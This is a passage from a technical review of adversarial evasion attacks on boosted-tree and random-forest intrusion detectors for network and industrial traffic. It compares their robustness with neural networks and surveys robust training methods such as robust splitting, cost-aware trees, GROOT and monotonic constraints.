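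The researchers then added one altered copy of every malicious flow to the training data. On Bot-IoT, this kept the detection rates of XGBoost, LightGBM and the random forest above 97% under attack. But these rates are calculated only on malicious flows, so a model that flagged every flow would score 100%. Doubling the malicious flows in the training data could push a model in that direction. Bot-IoT is poorly suited to checking for this, because only 477 of its 668,522 flows are benign.

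In the power-system study, da Silva Júnior and colleagues used a neural surrogate, trained on the detectors' own training data, to alter attack samples. One of their two methods changes every feature slightly. To do that in a real grid, an attacker would have to falsify 116 measurements from four separate instruments, as well as log entries.

Both methods lowered XGBoost's F1 on this dataset from about 85%. On the substation messages, the method that changes every feature raised it from just over 90% to about 99%. Since the researchers altered only attack samples, the higher F1 means that XGBoost caught more of them after the change, evidently because the surrogate-based changes moved them closer to what the trees classify as attacks. This shows only that these particular changes failed against XGBoost, not that it is robust. The researchers name their use of fixed settings as a limitation.

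AdIoTack is the only one of these studies that carried out the altered attacks on a live network. Its random forest learned the normal traffic of nine household devices and raised an alarm when a device's traffic no longer matched that pattern. The attacker knew the whole model and used the devices to bounce large numbers of packets to a victim.

The live test gave different results from the calculations. For an Amazon Echo speaker, altered samples evaded the model when the researchers replayed recorded data, but they couldn't carry out the attack on the live network because the speaker didn't respond in the way it required. An attacker couldn't evade detection on a camera because its normal traffic already exceeded a limit that every evasive combination had to stay within. The model checked traffic once a minute, and for one motion sensor the success rate fell from 100% to 23% when the attacker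 was half a minute out of step.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues traced the weakness to the fact that a tree's output stays constant beyond its last threshold, which is also true of boosted trees. A leaf that accepts a slightly high packet count may therefore accept an enormous one. To fix this, they added upper limits to the leaves, taken from the highest values in the benign training data, without retraining the forest.

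The patched forest detected 92% of the altered attacks, with the same accuracy and false-positive rate on the test data as before. The attacks that still escaped sent at most 636 packets a minute, whereas the original model set no limit on the rate. A detector may therefore reduce the damage even if an attacker can still evade it. The limits depend on training data that include the busiest normal periods, which seems a more realistic requirement for a controller with a fixed routine than for a laptop.

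Hoque and colleagues compared physically infeasible and feasible changes. Two adaptive attacks altered the grid features in ways the researchers call infeasible, and reduced the forest's macro-F1 to 0.67 and 0.34. Training on altered samples recovered part of the loss, as did randomized smoothing, which classifies an input using many slightly noisy copies of it. When the researchers searched for physically feasible changes on a simulated grid with 14 connection points, they found the same pattern of vulnerability, although physical limits narrowed the attacker's options.

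*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, the water-treatment study from 2025, is about training and doesn't measure evasion. Its abstract reports 95% accuracy, but 88% of the test rows were normal, so the random forest reached 88% accuracy without detecting any attacks. Gradient boosting had the best detection rate, about 63%, with no false alarms. Even that rate may be inflated, because the synthetic training samples were altered versions of the test attacks.

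### From altered rows to real equipment

The evidence closest to a working plant concerns neural networks. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes two earlier studies of detectors that model an industrial process. Zizzo and colleagues found that an attacker could hide real attacks on a water-treatment system by compromising an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors. Erba and colleagues hid attacks in real time on an industrial testbed by falsifying some of the sensor readings within physical limits they had learned from data. But replaying old readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the monitored features.

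An attacker may therefore not need to control every sensor, although the number depends on the method and the plant. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes from Erba and colleagues' work that process and physical limits make industrial attacks substantially different from conventional altered inputs. It is unclear how these figures would change for boosted trees. A tree ensemble that classifies one moment at a time doesn't check whether a reading follows from earlier ones unless it has features for that, so it may give an attacker more freedom than a model that reads a sequence.

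Hoque and colleagues searched for feasible changes in a simulation that used a simplified, linear model of the grid. They point out that false readings designed to fit that model generally don't fit the full equations, so a control room's checks might catch some changes that count as feasible in the simulation.

Feature-space tests can also understate what an attacker can do. Zizzo's and Erba's teams assumed that the attacker changes the values that devices report. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* studies an attack that changes when the messages arrive but leaves the values alone. A robustness test that altered only the values would miss this attack, and so would a certificate that treated the timing features as fixed.

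A feature-space test of boosted trees is therefore most useful for finding weak spots and ruling out some attacks. It can't estimate how often an attacker would succeed against a plant. Estimating that would require a test that changes real messages or signals, recalculates the features from them and confirms that the process still reaches the unsafe state. None of these studies of boosted trees did all three.

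## Boosted trees and neural networks under the same attacks

A feature-space test can still compare two detectors if both are tested under the same conditions. Published comparisons of tree ensembles and neural networks give sharply different results. In Zaro's tests, XGBoost still caught 99.3% of attacks after the largest changes, while one neural network caught 18.7%. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the smallest change cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%, while a neural network still had 95.5% accuracy.

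### What a fair comparison needs

The detectors should use the same training data and features. They should also have the same false-positive rate, because otherwise one can seem more robust only because its lower alarm threshold makes it raise more alarms. The two shortest ways of stopping the three-tree detector's alarm at (60, 0.5) lower the score to −0.2 and −0.9. If the operator lowered the alarm threshold from 0 to −1, neither would work, but harmless traffic that scores −0.9 would also cause alarms.

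The attacker should be able to change the same features by the same amounts against every model. The search method may have to differ, because gradient-based attacks often find no evasions against trees. It is reasonable to score each model by its worst result across several strong attacks. Testing every model on the same altered inputs can bias the comparison, because the tester has to make those inputs with one particular model and they tend to work best on similar ones.

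In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) altered network flows to attack a neural network by following its gradients and a random forest by estimating gradients. The neural network's accuracy was 72.0% and the forest's was 79.5%, but the forest faced the weaker test. Gradient estimation also made XGBoost look robust in Rajhans and Khawarey's comparison, so it may have made the forest look more robust than it is.

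In the same experiment, a support vector machine had the highest accuracy of any single undefended model, at 86.5%. Its accuracy, precision and F1 exactly match those of a model that gives every sample the same label. A detector can therefore have high accuracy under attack even when it has stopped distinguishing attacks from benign traffic.

### Four detectors on corrected office traffic

Zaro came closest to meeting these conditions, using the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The four detectors were a random forest with 100 trees, XGBoost with 300 trees, a convolutional network and a transformer. The convolutional network applies small filters along the list of features, and the transformer learns how much weight to give each feature based on the others. All four detectors were trained on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each of six attack families.

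Zaro set each alarm threshold so that 1% of a separate set of benign flows raised an alarm, and ran the experiment five times with different random samples. The simulated attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. The other 40, which include the server's responses, the TCP flags and the protocol fields, stayed fixed.

The attack budget was measured in standard deviations of each feature's logarithm. For a typical controllable feature, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double or halve the value, and a budget of 0.5 allows a fivefold change. Zaro treats 0.5 as a stress test, because a real attacker would probably struggle to change a feature that much.

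The main test was a search that used the detector's scores. It went through the controllable features in random order, tried raising and lowering each one by the full budget, and kept any change that reduced the score. After two passes, the detection rates were as follows:

| Model | Unaltered attacks (%) | Budget 0.2 (%) | Budget 0.5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
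| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 18.7 |

The trees' lead is modest at the more realistic budget and very large at 0.5. The convolutional network's result at 0.5 ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across the five runs, and even its best run was far behind the trees.

Rajhans and Khawarey tested their own neural network only with gradient methods, because they considered these stronger than queries when the gradients are available. In Zaro's tests, queries did more damage. Under a gradient attack with a budget of 0.5, the convolutional network detected 22.0% of attacks and the transformer 82.4%, both higher rates than under the score-based search. A gradient method with more steps might have done more damage, but these results are a good reason to test a neural network with both kinds of attack.

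Randomly mixing old and new flows in the training and test sets doesn't explain the ranking either. With Zaro's time-ordered split, the worst result at budgets up to 0.2 was 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the convolutional network. This test did not include the transformer.

### Exact bounds for the trees

The score-based search tries only the two ends of each feature's range, so it could miss a region of feature values where a tree ensemble raises no alarm. Zaro therefore also ran a search that tries values just below and above the trees' split thresholds. At a budget of 0.5, XGBoost still detected 99.2% of the altered attacks and the forest 99.3%.

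That search still changes one feature at a time and could miss an evasion that needs several changes together. To rule this out, Zaro used the integer-programming method of Kantchelian and colleagues on up to 200 flows per family in each run. It gave these limits on the detection rate:

| Model | Budget | At least (%) | At most (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 0.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random forest | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
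| XGBoost | 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

The solver found 55 evasions and left 49 cases undecided, which is why most of the limits differ. These results don't quite agree with the threshold search, where XGBoost's detection rate was 99.7% for a budget of 0.2. The two tests can't have covered exactly the same flows under the same limits, but the discrepancy is only about three flows in a thousand.

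There is no such proof for the neural networks, and a better search might find more evasions against them. The trees' real lead could therefore be larger than the measured lead, but it is unlikely to be much smaller for these budgets and features.

### Most altered flows were impossible

Zaro checked eight formulas that link flow features, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. All eight held for every unaltered test flow. On average, a formula failed for 74% to 93% of the altered flows, depending on the attack method and budget.

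Zaro then repeated most of the tests, recalculating the dependent features after every step. With a budget of 0.5, XGBoost detected 99.4% of the altered attacks, the transformer 65.6% and the convolutional network 20.7%. All three rates are within about two percentage points of the earlier results, so the impossible flows don't explain why the trees did better.

### Robustness did not predict detection of new attacks

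Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks, and mixtures of attacks from two families, as substitutes for new ones, and to use held-out attack families only to check that the substitutes were realistic. The held-out families were much harder to detect than the substitutes, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

For this test, Zaro retrained each detector six times, leaving out a different family each time. These are the detection rates for the missing family, still at a false-positive rate of 1%:

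| Family left out | Random forest (%) | XGBoost (%) | Convolutional network (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denial of service from one source | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
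| Mean | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

XGBoost and the random forest were equally robust to altered attacks, each with a worst result of 99.7% at budgets up to 0.2, but the forest detected almost twice as many flows from unseen families. XGBoost's lead over the convolutional network comes entirely from the family in the first row. Across the other five families, the network averages 30.1% and XGBoost 28.6%.

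XGBoost did much better on mixtures of known attacks, catching 93.4% of them, probably because a mixture still resembles the attacks it came from.

The results for a single family can depend heavily on which flows are in the training data. The forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about 25% in the other three. The transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The botnet and web-attack rows are the least reliable because each run had only 221 botnet and 32 web-attack test flows.

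Much of this weakness does not show in AUROC. Averaged over the held-out families, AUROC was 0.966 for XGBoost and 0.963 for the forest, although the two were not equally good at finding new attacks. For unseen port scans, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but detected fewer than 10% of them. Most scans scored higher than most benign flows, but lower than the top 1% of benign flows.

Zaro also trained versions of the tree ensembles that treated each known attack family as a separate class and raised an alarm when confidence in the benign class was low. This increased XGBoost's average for unseen families to 52.7% but reduced the forest's to 67.0%.

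### A second dataset of the same kind

Zaro repeated the main experiment on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three runs and without the transformer. The middle column shows the worst result at budgets up to 0.2.

| Model | Altered attacks detected (%) | Unseen families detected, mean (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 99.8 | 83.3 |
| XGBoost | 99.1 | 71.0 |
| Convolutional network | 96.3 | 28.5 |

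The models ranked in the same order as before, although the convolutional network was closer to the trees on altered attacks. With password guessing left out of training, XGBoost detected practically all of it on this dataset, compared with 4.2% on the first. The detection rate for unseen password guessing evidently depends as much on the dataset as on the model.

Both datasets contain office-type traffic, with no sensor readings or control commands. The assumption that an attacker can't change the server's responses may also be less realistic in a plant, where an attacker who has taken over a controller can change what it sends back. XGBoost could then be easier to evade than these results suggest.

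### Comparisons that favour neural networks

The strongest contrary result comes from *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which compared a random forest with two neural networks on flows from internet-connected devices. The paper calls one of the networks convolutional, but its layers are fully connected. The researchers used this network's gradients to alter the test flows, then gave the same altered flows to the forest.

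At a budget of 0.01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy was 26.8%, and it stayed close to that at 0.05 and 0.1. Across the same three budgets, the network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 56.1% and then 49.5%. Under a stronger gradient method at 0.1, the network had almost no advantage, with 28.7% accuracy compared with the forest's 28.0%.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* also found a neural network harder to evade, this time in comparison with a boosted model. In it, Li altered flows from five datasets using an XGBoost surrogate and tested them on LightGBM and a network with three hidden layers. The gradient-estimation method changed LightGBM's prediction for 7.5% to 47.8% of the samples it had classified correctly, depending on the dataset. The network's range was 0.9% to 22.2%, and its rate was lower than LightGBM's on all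 five datasets.

Results from industrial data are more mixed. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) tested a single decision tree and three small neural networks on 100 samples, using an attack that relies only on the model's verdicts. The tree and a convolutional network each lost about 45 percentage points of accuracy, while the other two neural networks lost about 88. Every feature was a 0 or 1 marking something such as the protocol, so many of the altered values probably did not correspond to real traffic. As in Zaro's study, robustness did not predict how well the models handled something new, in this case traffic from other computer networks.

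The conditions differed in several ways at once:

| Study | More robust model | Features open to change | Unit of the budget | Samples altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro | Tree ensembles | 42 of 82 | Standard deviations of the logarithm | Attacks |
| *Categorical Robustness Assessment* | Neural networks | All 30 | Standard deviations | Attacks and benign |
| *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* | Neural network | 14 to 27, depending on the dataset | Share of the feature's range | Attacks and benign |
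| Hakim and colleagues | Tree level with one network, ahead of two | All 16 | None stated | Attacks and benign |

### The choice of test and surrogate

The best-supported reason for the disagreement is the choice of test. Rajhans and Khawarey showed that the same XGBoost model can look robust or fragile depending on the method. When the altered inputs are made using another model, the choice of that surrogate also matters. Li's XGBoost surrogate made the same prediction as LightGBM on 89% to 98% of samples, and the same prediction as the neural network on 81% to 88%. Inputs that fool XGBoost should therefore transfer better to LightGBM, and Li acknowledges that this may explain the neural network's low numbers.

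Alatawi's comparison used a neural surrogate and produced the opposite ranking, with LightGBM and XGBoost detecting far more altered attacks than the surrogate did. Meskini and colleagues also used a neural surrogate, but their tree ensembles lost more than the neural networks did on the charging data.

Li's study also tried neural and linear surrogates, but only against language models. Testing LightGBM and the neural network on the inputs made with those surrogates would show how much of the difference comes from the surrogate.

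The surrogate can't explain the random forest's collapse, though. Zaro used the same kind of surrogate and target, altering attacks with a neural network's gradients and giving them to a random forest, and the forest still detected practically all of them at a budget of 0.5.

### Open features and Zaro's conjecture

Zaro had not expected the trees to resist the attacks so well, and suggests this may be because many of their splits use server responses and TCP flags, which the attacker couldn't change. Someone could test this conjecture by counting those splits, or by repeating the exact search with the attacker allowed to change the fixed features.

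The older handwritten-digit experiment fits the idea, because the attacker could change every pixel and boosted trees were among the least robust models. Other evidence suggests that preventing the attacker from changing some features isn't enough. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), constrained changes to traffic from internet-connected devices reduced XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on another.

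Li's results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 support the same conclusion. The attacker could change 14 of 25 features, or 56%, close to the 51% in Zaro's version of the dataset. Yet the attack changed nearly half of LightGBM's correct predictions, while Zaro's XGBoost missed less than 1% of attacks at budgets up to 0.2. The share of features the attacker can change therefore can't fully explain the difference, although it may matter which features they are.

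For the random forest, the open features included each flow's timestamp and identifier. A forest can learn the recording schedule from timestamps, as LightGBM did in Roy and Minu's experiment. If flows were spread evenly over five days, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move the timestamp by about 21 minutes, possibly into a period with different traffic. Repeating the test without these two features would show whether they caused the collapse.

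A scaling mistake could also explain these results. If the forest was trained on features in one scale and received the altered flows in another, its accuracy would collapse at even the smallest budget and barely change as the budget grew, which is the pattern in the results. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but passing unaltered flows through the same steps would test for it.

### The same budget in different units

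A budget of 0.05 can mean very different changes. Suppose the number of bytes sent ranges from 0 to 100,000 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and an attack flow sends 60 bytes. The last row uses the spread of the median controllable feature in Zaro's data.

| Unit of the budget | Largest allowed value (bytes) |
|---|---:|
| Share of the range | 5,060 |
| Standard deviations | 310 |
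| Standard deviations of the logarithm | 71 |

In the first case, a tiny probe can turn into a sizeable transfer and cross many split thresholds, while in the last case it stays tiny. This could explain much of the difference between Li's results and Zaro's, but neither study tried both scales on the same models. Both compared models at several budgets, but that doesn't test this explanation if all the budgets use one scale.

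### Benign samples, alarm thresholds and data

Altering benign samples as well as attacks could also affect the ranking. When Li calculated some results for attacks alone, the gap between language models and conventional detectors remained, which is partial evidence that the benign samples didn't cause it. The paper doesn't establish whether they affected how LightGBM ranked against the neural network.

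The random forest's overall scores suggest that its main problem was missing attacks. A model that labeled every flow benign would have had an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of about 0.11, close to the forest's 26.8% and 0.116. However, *Categorical Robustness Assessment* reports that the forest almost completely failed to classify benign traffic correctly, which doesn't fit this explanation. The full counts of correct and incorrect labels would resolve the contradiction.

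The alarm threshold may also have made Zaro's trees harder to evade. Most of the other studies counted a sample as an attack if the model gave that label the highest probability. In Zaro's version with separate attack classes, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was low enough to flag every flow that the model would have labelled an attack, and some others. If the same was true of the ordinary XGBoost detector, an attacker had to push the score lower than in those studies. This is a conjecture, which Zaro could check by recalculating the results with the usual threshold.

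The data probably matter too. Vitorino and colleagues found LightGBM easy to evade on Bot-IoT, one of the two datasets on which *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* found XGBoost fragile. Boosted trees are therefore unlikely to be as robust everywhere as they were on Zaro's datasets. But the studies also used different methods and limits, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the data.

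### Networks trained to resist altered inputs

Zaro's neural networks had only ordinary training, without altered attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey added altered samples equal to 20% of a neural network's training data, which raised its robustness index by 0.08 to 0.12 but lowered its accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. They measured the robustness gain with a gradient method, while the main gains for their retrained XGBoost models came from random search, so the two aren't comparable.

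A network trained this way might therefore close some of the gap that Zaro found. Testing this would require retraining the convolutional network and the transformer on altered attacks and then repeating the score-based search at the same 1% false-positive rate.

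## Making boosted trees harder to evade

Zaro's boosted trees were also trained only in the ordinary way. Since 2019, researchers have developed training methods that make boosted trees harder to evade, as well as separate checks that run alongside a finished detector. The training methods are easier to test because they still produce a sum of trees. An exact solver can find the smallest change that evades such a model, and even an attacker who knows about the defence can't succeed with a smaller one. Testing a separate check requires an attack that tries to evade the detector and the check at once, and none of the studies of such checks below included this test.

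### Scoring a split by its worst case

Ordinary training scores a split by which training rows fall on each side of the threshold, however close to it they lie. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) assumed that an attacker can move every feature of every training row by up to a fixed amount. Only rows within that distance of the threshold can change sides, and their method scores the split by the arrangement of those rows that gives the worst result.

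Take the four rows from the earlier example, with the message rate divided by 100 and a pressure change added:

| Row | Message rate | Pressure change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Attack 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Attack 2 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Attack 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training splits on the message rate at 0.50, which separates the benign row from the attacks. With a budget of 0.07, however, the benign row can rise to 0.51 and Attack 1 can fall to 0.49. That gives four possible arrangements:

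| What moves | Left side | Right side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Nothing | 1 benign | 3 attacks | 0.49 |
| Benign row goes right | Empty | All four rows | 0.00 |
| Attack 1 goes left | 1 benign, 1 attack | 2 attacks | 0.08 |
| Both change sides | 1 attack | 1 benign, 2 attacks | −0.08 |

The split therefore scores −0.08. A split on the pressure change at 0.31 puts the benign row and Attack 1 on the left and the other attacks on the right. Its ordinary gain is only 0.08, but no row lies within 0.07 of the threshold, so its worst-case gain is also 0.08. This is the highest worst-case gain of any split here, so robust training chooses it.

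A drawback of this choice is that the left leaf holds one attack and one benign row, so its value is 0 and later trees have to separate the two. With a budget of 0.05, neither row could reach the rate threshold, so training would choose the rate split instead.

The number of arrangements doubles with each row near the threshold, so the XGBoost version of the method checks only four: no row moves, all nearby rows go left, all go right, or all change sides. These are all the possibilities in the example, but with more rows the shortcut can miss the worst arrangement and overrate a split.

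Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared robust and ordinary XGBoost models on 11 datasets. For five of them, an exact solver measured the average smallest L∞ change that altered a verdict:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, robust (%) | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | 96.4 | 97.8 | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3 | 78.6 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
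| RNA sequences | 96.5 | 88.0 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Misfires in a physical system | 98.0 | 95.9 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.8 | 99.7 | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The digits model became almost five times as robust with hardly any loss of accuracy. Most pixels are fully black or white, so training can move a threshold to the middle of the range without putting many images on the wrong side. Such gains are probably harder to get with continuous sensor readings. The misfire data are the closest of the five datasets to a plant's readings, and their error rate doubled for a 19% increase in distance. On each of the two medical datasets, the increase in accuracy amounts to about two test samples.

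Robust splitting, which applies from the first tree, also avoids a weakness of Kantchelian and colleagues' retraining. That retraining made their digits model easier to evade in L∞. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the earliest trees stayed in the sum but had never trained on the altered images from later rounds.

### Training against a proven bound

Andriushchenko and Hein objected that robust splitting only approximates the worst case, with no guarantee. Their method trains on the quick certificate described earlier, which adds up the lowest value each tree can give an attack within the budget, or the highest value for a benign row. Each new tree reduces the loss at this worst-case total instead of at the ordinary score.

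The three-tree detector gives the attack at (0.60, 0.5) a score of 2.4. With log loss, the slope at that score is only −0.08, so in ordinary training this row would have little influence on the next tree. Each tree's lowest value within an L∞ budget of 0.12 adds up to a score of −0.9. Using that score instead gives a slope of −0.71, so the attack would influence the next tree much more.

The loss at the worst-case total is an upper bound on the true loss under attack. A pruning step removes splits that would raise this bound, so every new tree lowers it. This guarantee covers only the training rows, so performance on new rows still needs testing.

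Andriushchenko and Hein compared four kinds of training on eight datasets, using trees of depth 4. The table covers five of the datasets and gives the share of test samples that each model misclassified or could be made to misclassify within the budget. Retraining here means adding altered samples in every round.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Ordinary (%) | Retraining (%) | Robust splitting (%) | Proven bound (%) |
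|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Two traffic signs, 0.031 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 4.7 |

Training on the bound did best on all eight datasets. On the traffic signs, the other two defences left the model easier to fool than ordinary training did, so a defender can't assume a robust method will help without measuring its effect.

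Making the trees harder to evade raised the error rate on unaltered data from 3.4% to 6.9% for the RNA sequences and from 22.7% to 27.3% for the diabetes data, but did not change it for the breast cancer data. Training also takes longer as the data grows. In the worst case, doubling the number of rows quadruples the training time, while for XGBoost it slightly more than doubles it.

The resulting trees compared fairly well with neural networks that other researchers had trained for provable robustness. For classifying all ten handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, the proven upper limit on the error rate was 12.5% for the trees and between 8.1% and 26.9% for three networks. These figures are from 2019 and concern images, so they give little guidance about network traffic today.

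### Different costs for different features

Both methods set the same limit on changes to every feature, in both directions, and let benign rows change as well as attacks. This poorly describes an attacker who can delay messages but can't tamper with a separately wired meter. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave each feature separate limits for increases and decreases. Someone who knows the system sorts the possible changes into four groups by their cost to the attacker, from negligible to high, and lower-cost changes get wider limits.

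Training then works much like robust splitting. The rows that could cross a threshold under these limits are uncertain, and the method assigns them one at a time to the side that makes the split worse. Even with equal limits for all features, this search usually found an assignment that harmed the split more than the one found by the four-case shortcut. On four standard datasets, the exact distance needed to evade boosted models trained this way was on average 1.25 times the distance for models trained with robust splitting and 2.78 times the distance for models trained ordinarily.

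The main test was on links spammers had posted on Twitter. The model used 25 features, such as the number of tweets from an account and the distance between the servers a link passed through. Spammers can easily tweet less, but tweeting much more looks suspicious. They can easily add distant servers, but making the route as short as a normal one would require expensive servers close together.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the models by using an exact solver to simulate an attacker with full knowledge of the model and these costs. The cost of an evasion was the weighted sum of the changes, with each feature scaled to the range 0 to 1. Changes in the second and third cost groups counted two and four times as much as those in the lowest-cost group, and the attacker could not make high-cost changes.

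| Training | False-positive rate (%) | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| Robust splitting, budget 0.03 | 5.49 | 0.080 |
| Robust splitting, budget 0.1 | 11.96 | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, narrowest limits | 2.05 | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, next narrowest | 4.09 | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, widest limits | 9.62 | 0.034 |

The paper highlights the model that made evasion 10.6 times as hard, but the one with the narrowest limits seems a better choice because it made evasion almost as hard with half the false-positive rate. Even so, an increase in that rate from 0.89% to 2.05% would add 11,600 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign records a day. The widest limits were worse on both measures, so preparing a detector for a stronger attacker can make it easier for every attacker to evade.

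Some of the improvement may have come from raising more alarms, because the models had different false-positive rates. The robust models were also much larger, which could matter on a controller with little memory. They had 150 trees of depth up to 24, while the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8.

Evasion distance alone can be misleading, as a random forest in the same study shows. On the misfire data, the new method, with equal limits for all features, raised the forest's average evasion distance from 0.028 to 0.111, the largest improvement apart from the digits. But the forest rarely predicted the minority class. Its accuracy was only 92.3%, when 90.5% of the test samples belonged to one class, and its AUROC was 0.75.

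### A faster way to build robust trees

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search for the worst arrangement of perturbed samples around a split with a formula. Their method, GROOT, also lets the user limit how far an attacker can change each feature in each direction and, more usefully for intrusion detection, specify that only attack samples can be changed.

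The formula relies on the fact that a split is useless when attacks make up the same share of the rows on both sides. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of benign rows on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the numbers of attacks that must stay there, and I₁ the number of attacks that can go either way. The worst case sends x of the movable attacks to the left, where

x = ( L₀ (R₁ + I₁) − L₁ R₀ ) / ( L₀ + R₀ )

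Suppose there are 30 benign rows on the left and 10 on the right. Of the 40 attacks, 4 must stay on the right and 36 can go either way. The formula gives x = 30 × 40 / 40 = 30. The left side then has 30 benign rows and 30 attacks, and the right side has 10 of each. Both sides are half attacks, so the split does not help separate attacks from benign rows. In practice the program rounds x to a whole number and keeps it between 0 and I₁.

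GROOT also tries more thresholds. If an attack has a value of 3.3 and can move by 0.2, GROOT tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the set of rows that can cross the threshold changes at those points. Another setting specifies what fraction of attackers will try to evade the detector. A low fraction protects accuracy on ordinary attacks, which may suit a plant where most intruders don't know a detector exists.

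Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Average accuracy under the strongest possible attack was about 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for robust splitting and 77% for GROOT. TREANT, a more exhaustive method, also reached about 77% but took roughly a hundred times as long as GROOT. The attacker could move samples of both classes in these tests, so the results don't show how much the attacks-only setting helps. Vos and Verwer left boosting and intrusion detection for later work.

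### Training on the worst altered version

Adversarial training, the usual way to make neural networks more robust, fits the model to altered versions of the training samples. *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) adapts this method to LightGBM. An attacker may be able to change a sample in infinitely many ways, but a tree's output can change only when a value crosses a threshold, and the thresholds come from the training data. Training therefore needs only one version of a sample for each combination of intervals between thresholds.

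The ideal loss for a row would be the highest loss among these versions, but a maximum is awkward to optimise because its slope can change abruptly. The method instead uses

loss = ln( e^(l₁) + e^(l₂) + … + e^(lₙ) )

where each l is the loss for one version. If three versions have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, this gives 76% of the weight in training to the third. Boosting then proceeds as usual, but pays most attention to the most damaging version of each row.

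The test used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker wanted low earners to pass as high earners, for example by overstating their working hours.

| Training | F1, unaltered | F1, altered | Recall | Precision, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary LightGBM | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| Altered samples added each round | 0.631 | 0.626 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
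| Adversarial training | 0.710 | 0.658 | 0.663 | 0.653 |

Adversarial training gave the best F1 with and without the attack, but it raised F1 under attack by less than 0.03. Adding altered samples in each round, as Kantchelian and colleagues had done, produced a model that the attack hardly affected, but this model found only half of the high earners. All the added samples were low earners, which pushed the model towards predicting low incomes. In an intrusion detector the added samples would be attacks, so the same imbalance would lead to more false alarms.

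Calzavara and colleagues tested every representative version of each row, so their evaluation is thorough for the attacker they chose. But the number of versions multiplies with each feature the attacker can change. If an attacker could move eight sensor readings across ten intervals each, every row would have 100 million versions.

### Features that can only raise the score

A detector is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the score, so an attacker who can only raise the feature can't use it to prevent an alarm. The three-tree detector happens to be monotonic in both its features. Sending extra messages therefore can't hide an attack from it, although slowing the attack down may.

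XGBoost has an option to enforce monotonicity in a feature during training. If every tree is monotonic in the same direction, their sum is too, so it is enough to constrain each tree. To keep the output from falling as the feature rises, XGBoost rejects a split on that feature if the branch for higher values would get the lower output. It also limits the leaves further down so that they can't reverse the order.

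Chen, Wang and colleagues describe earlier work by Incer and colleagues, who trained monotonic classifiers, assuming that some features are much easier to raise than to lower. For instance, it is much easier to add an unnecessary library to malware than to remove one the program needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues modeled both increases and decreases, because lowering a feature may be hard without being impossible.

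Monotonic constraints suit industrial features that count signs of trouble, such as malformed messages, failed logins or disagreements between duplicate sensors. A higher count rarely makes an attack less likely, and an attack that produces these signs can't easily avoid producing them.

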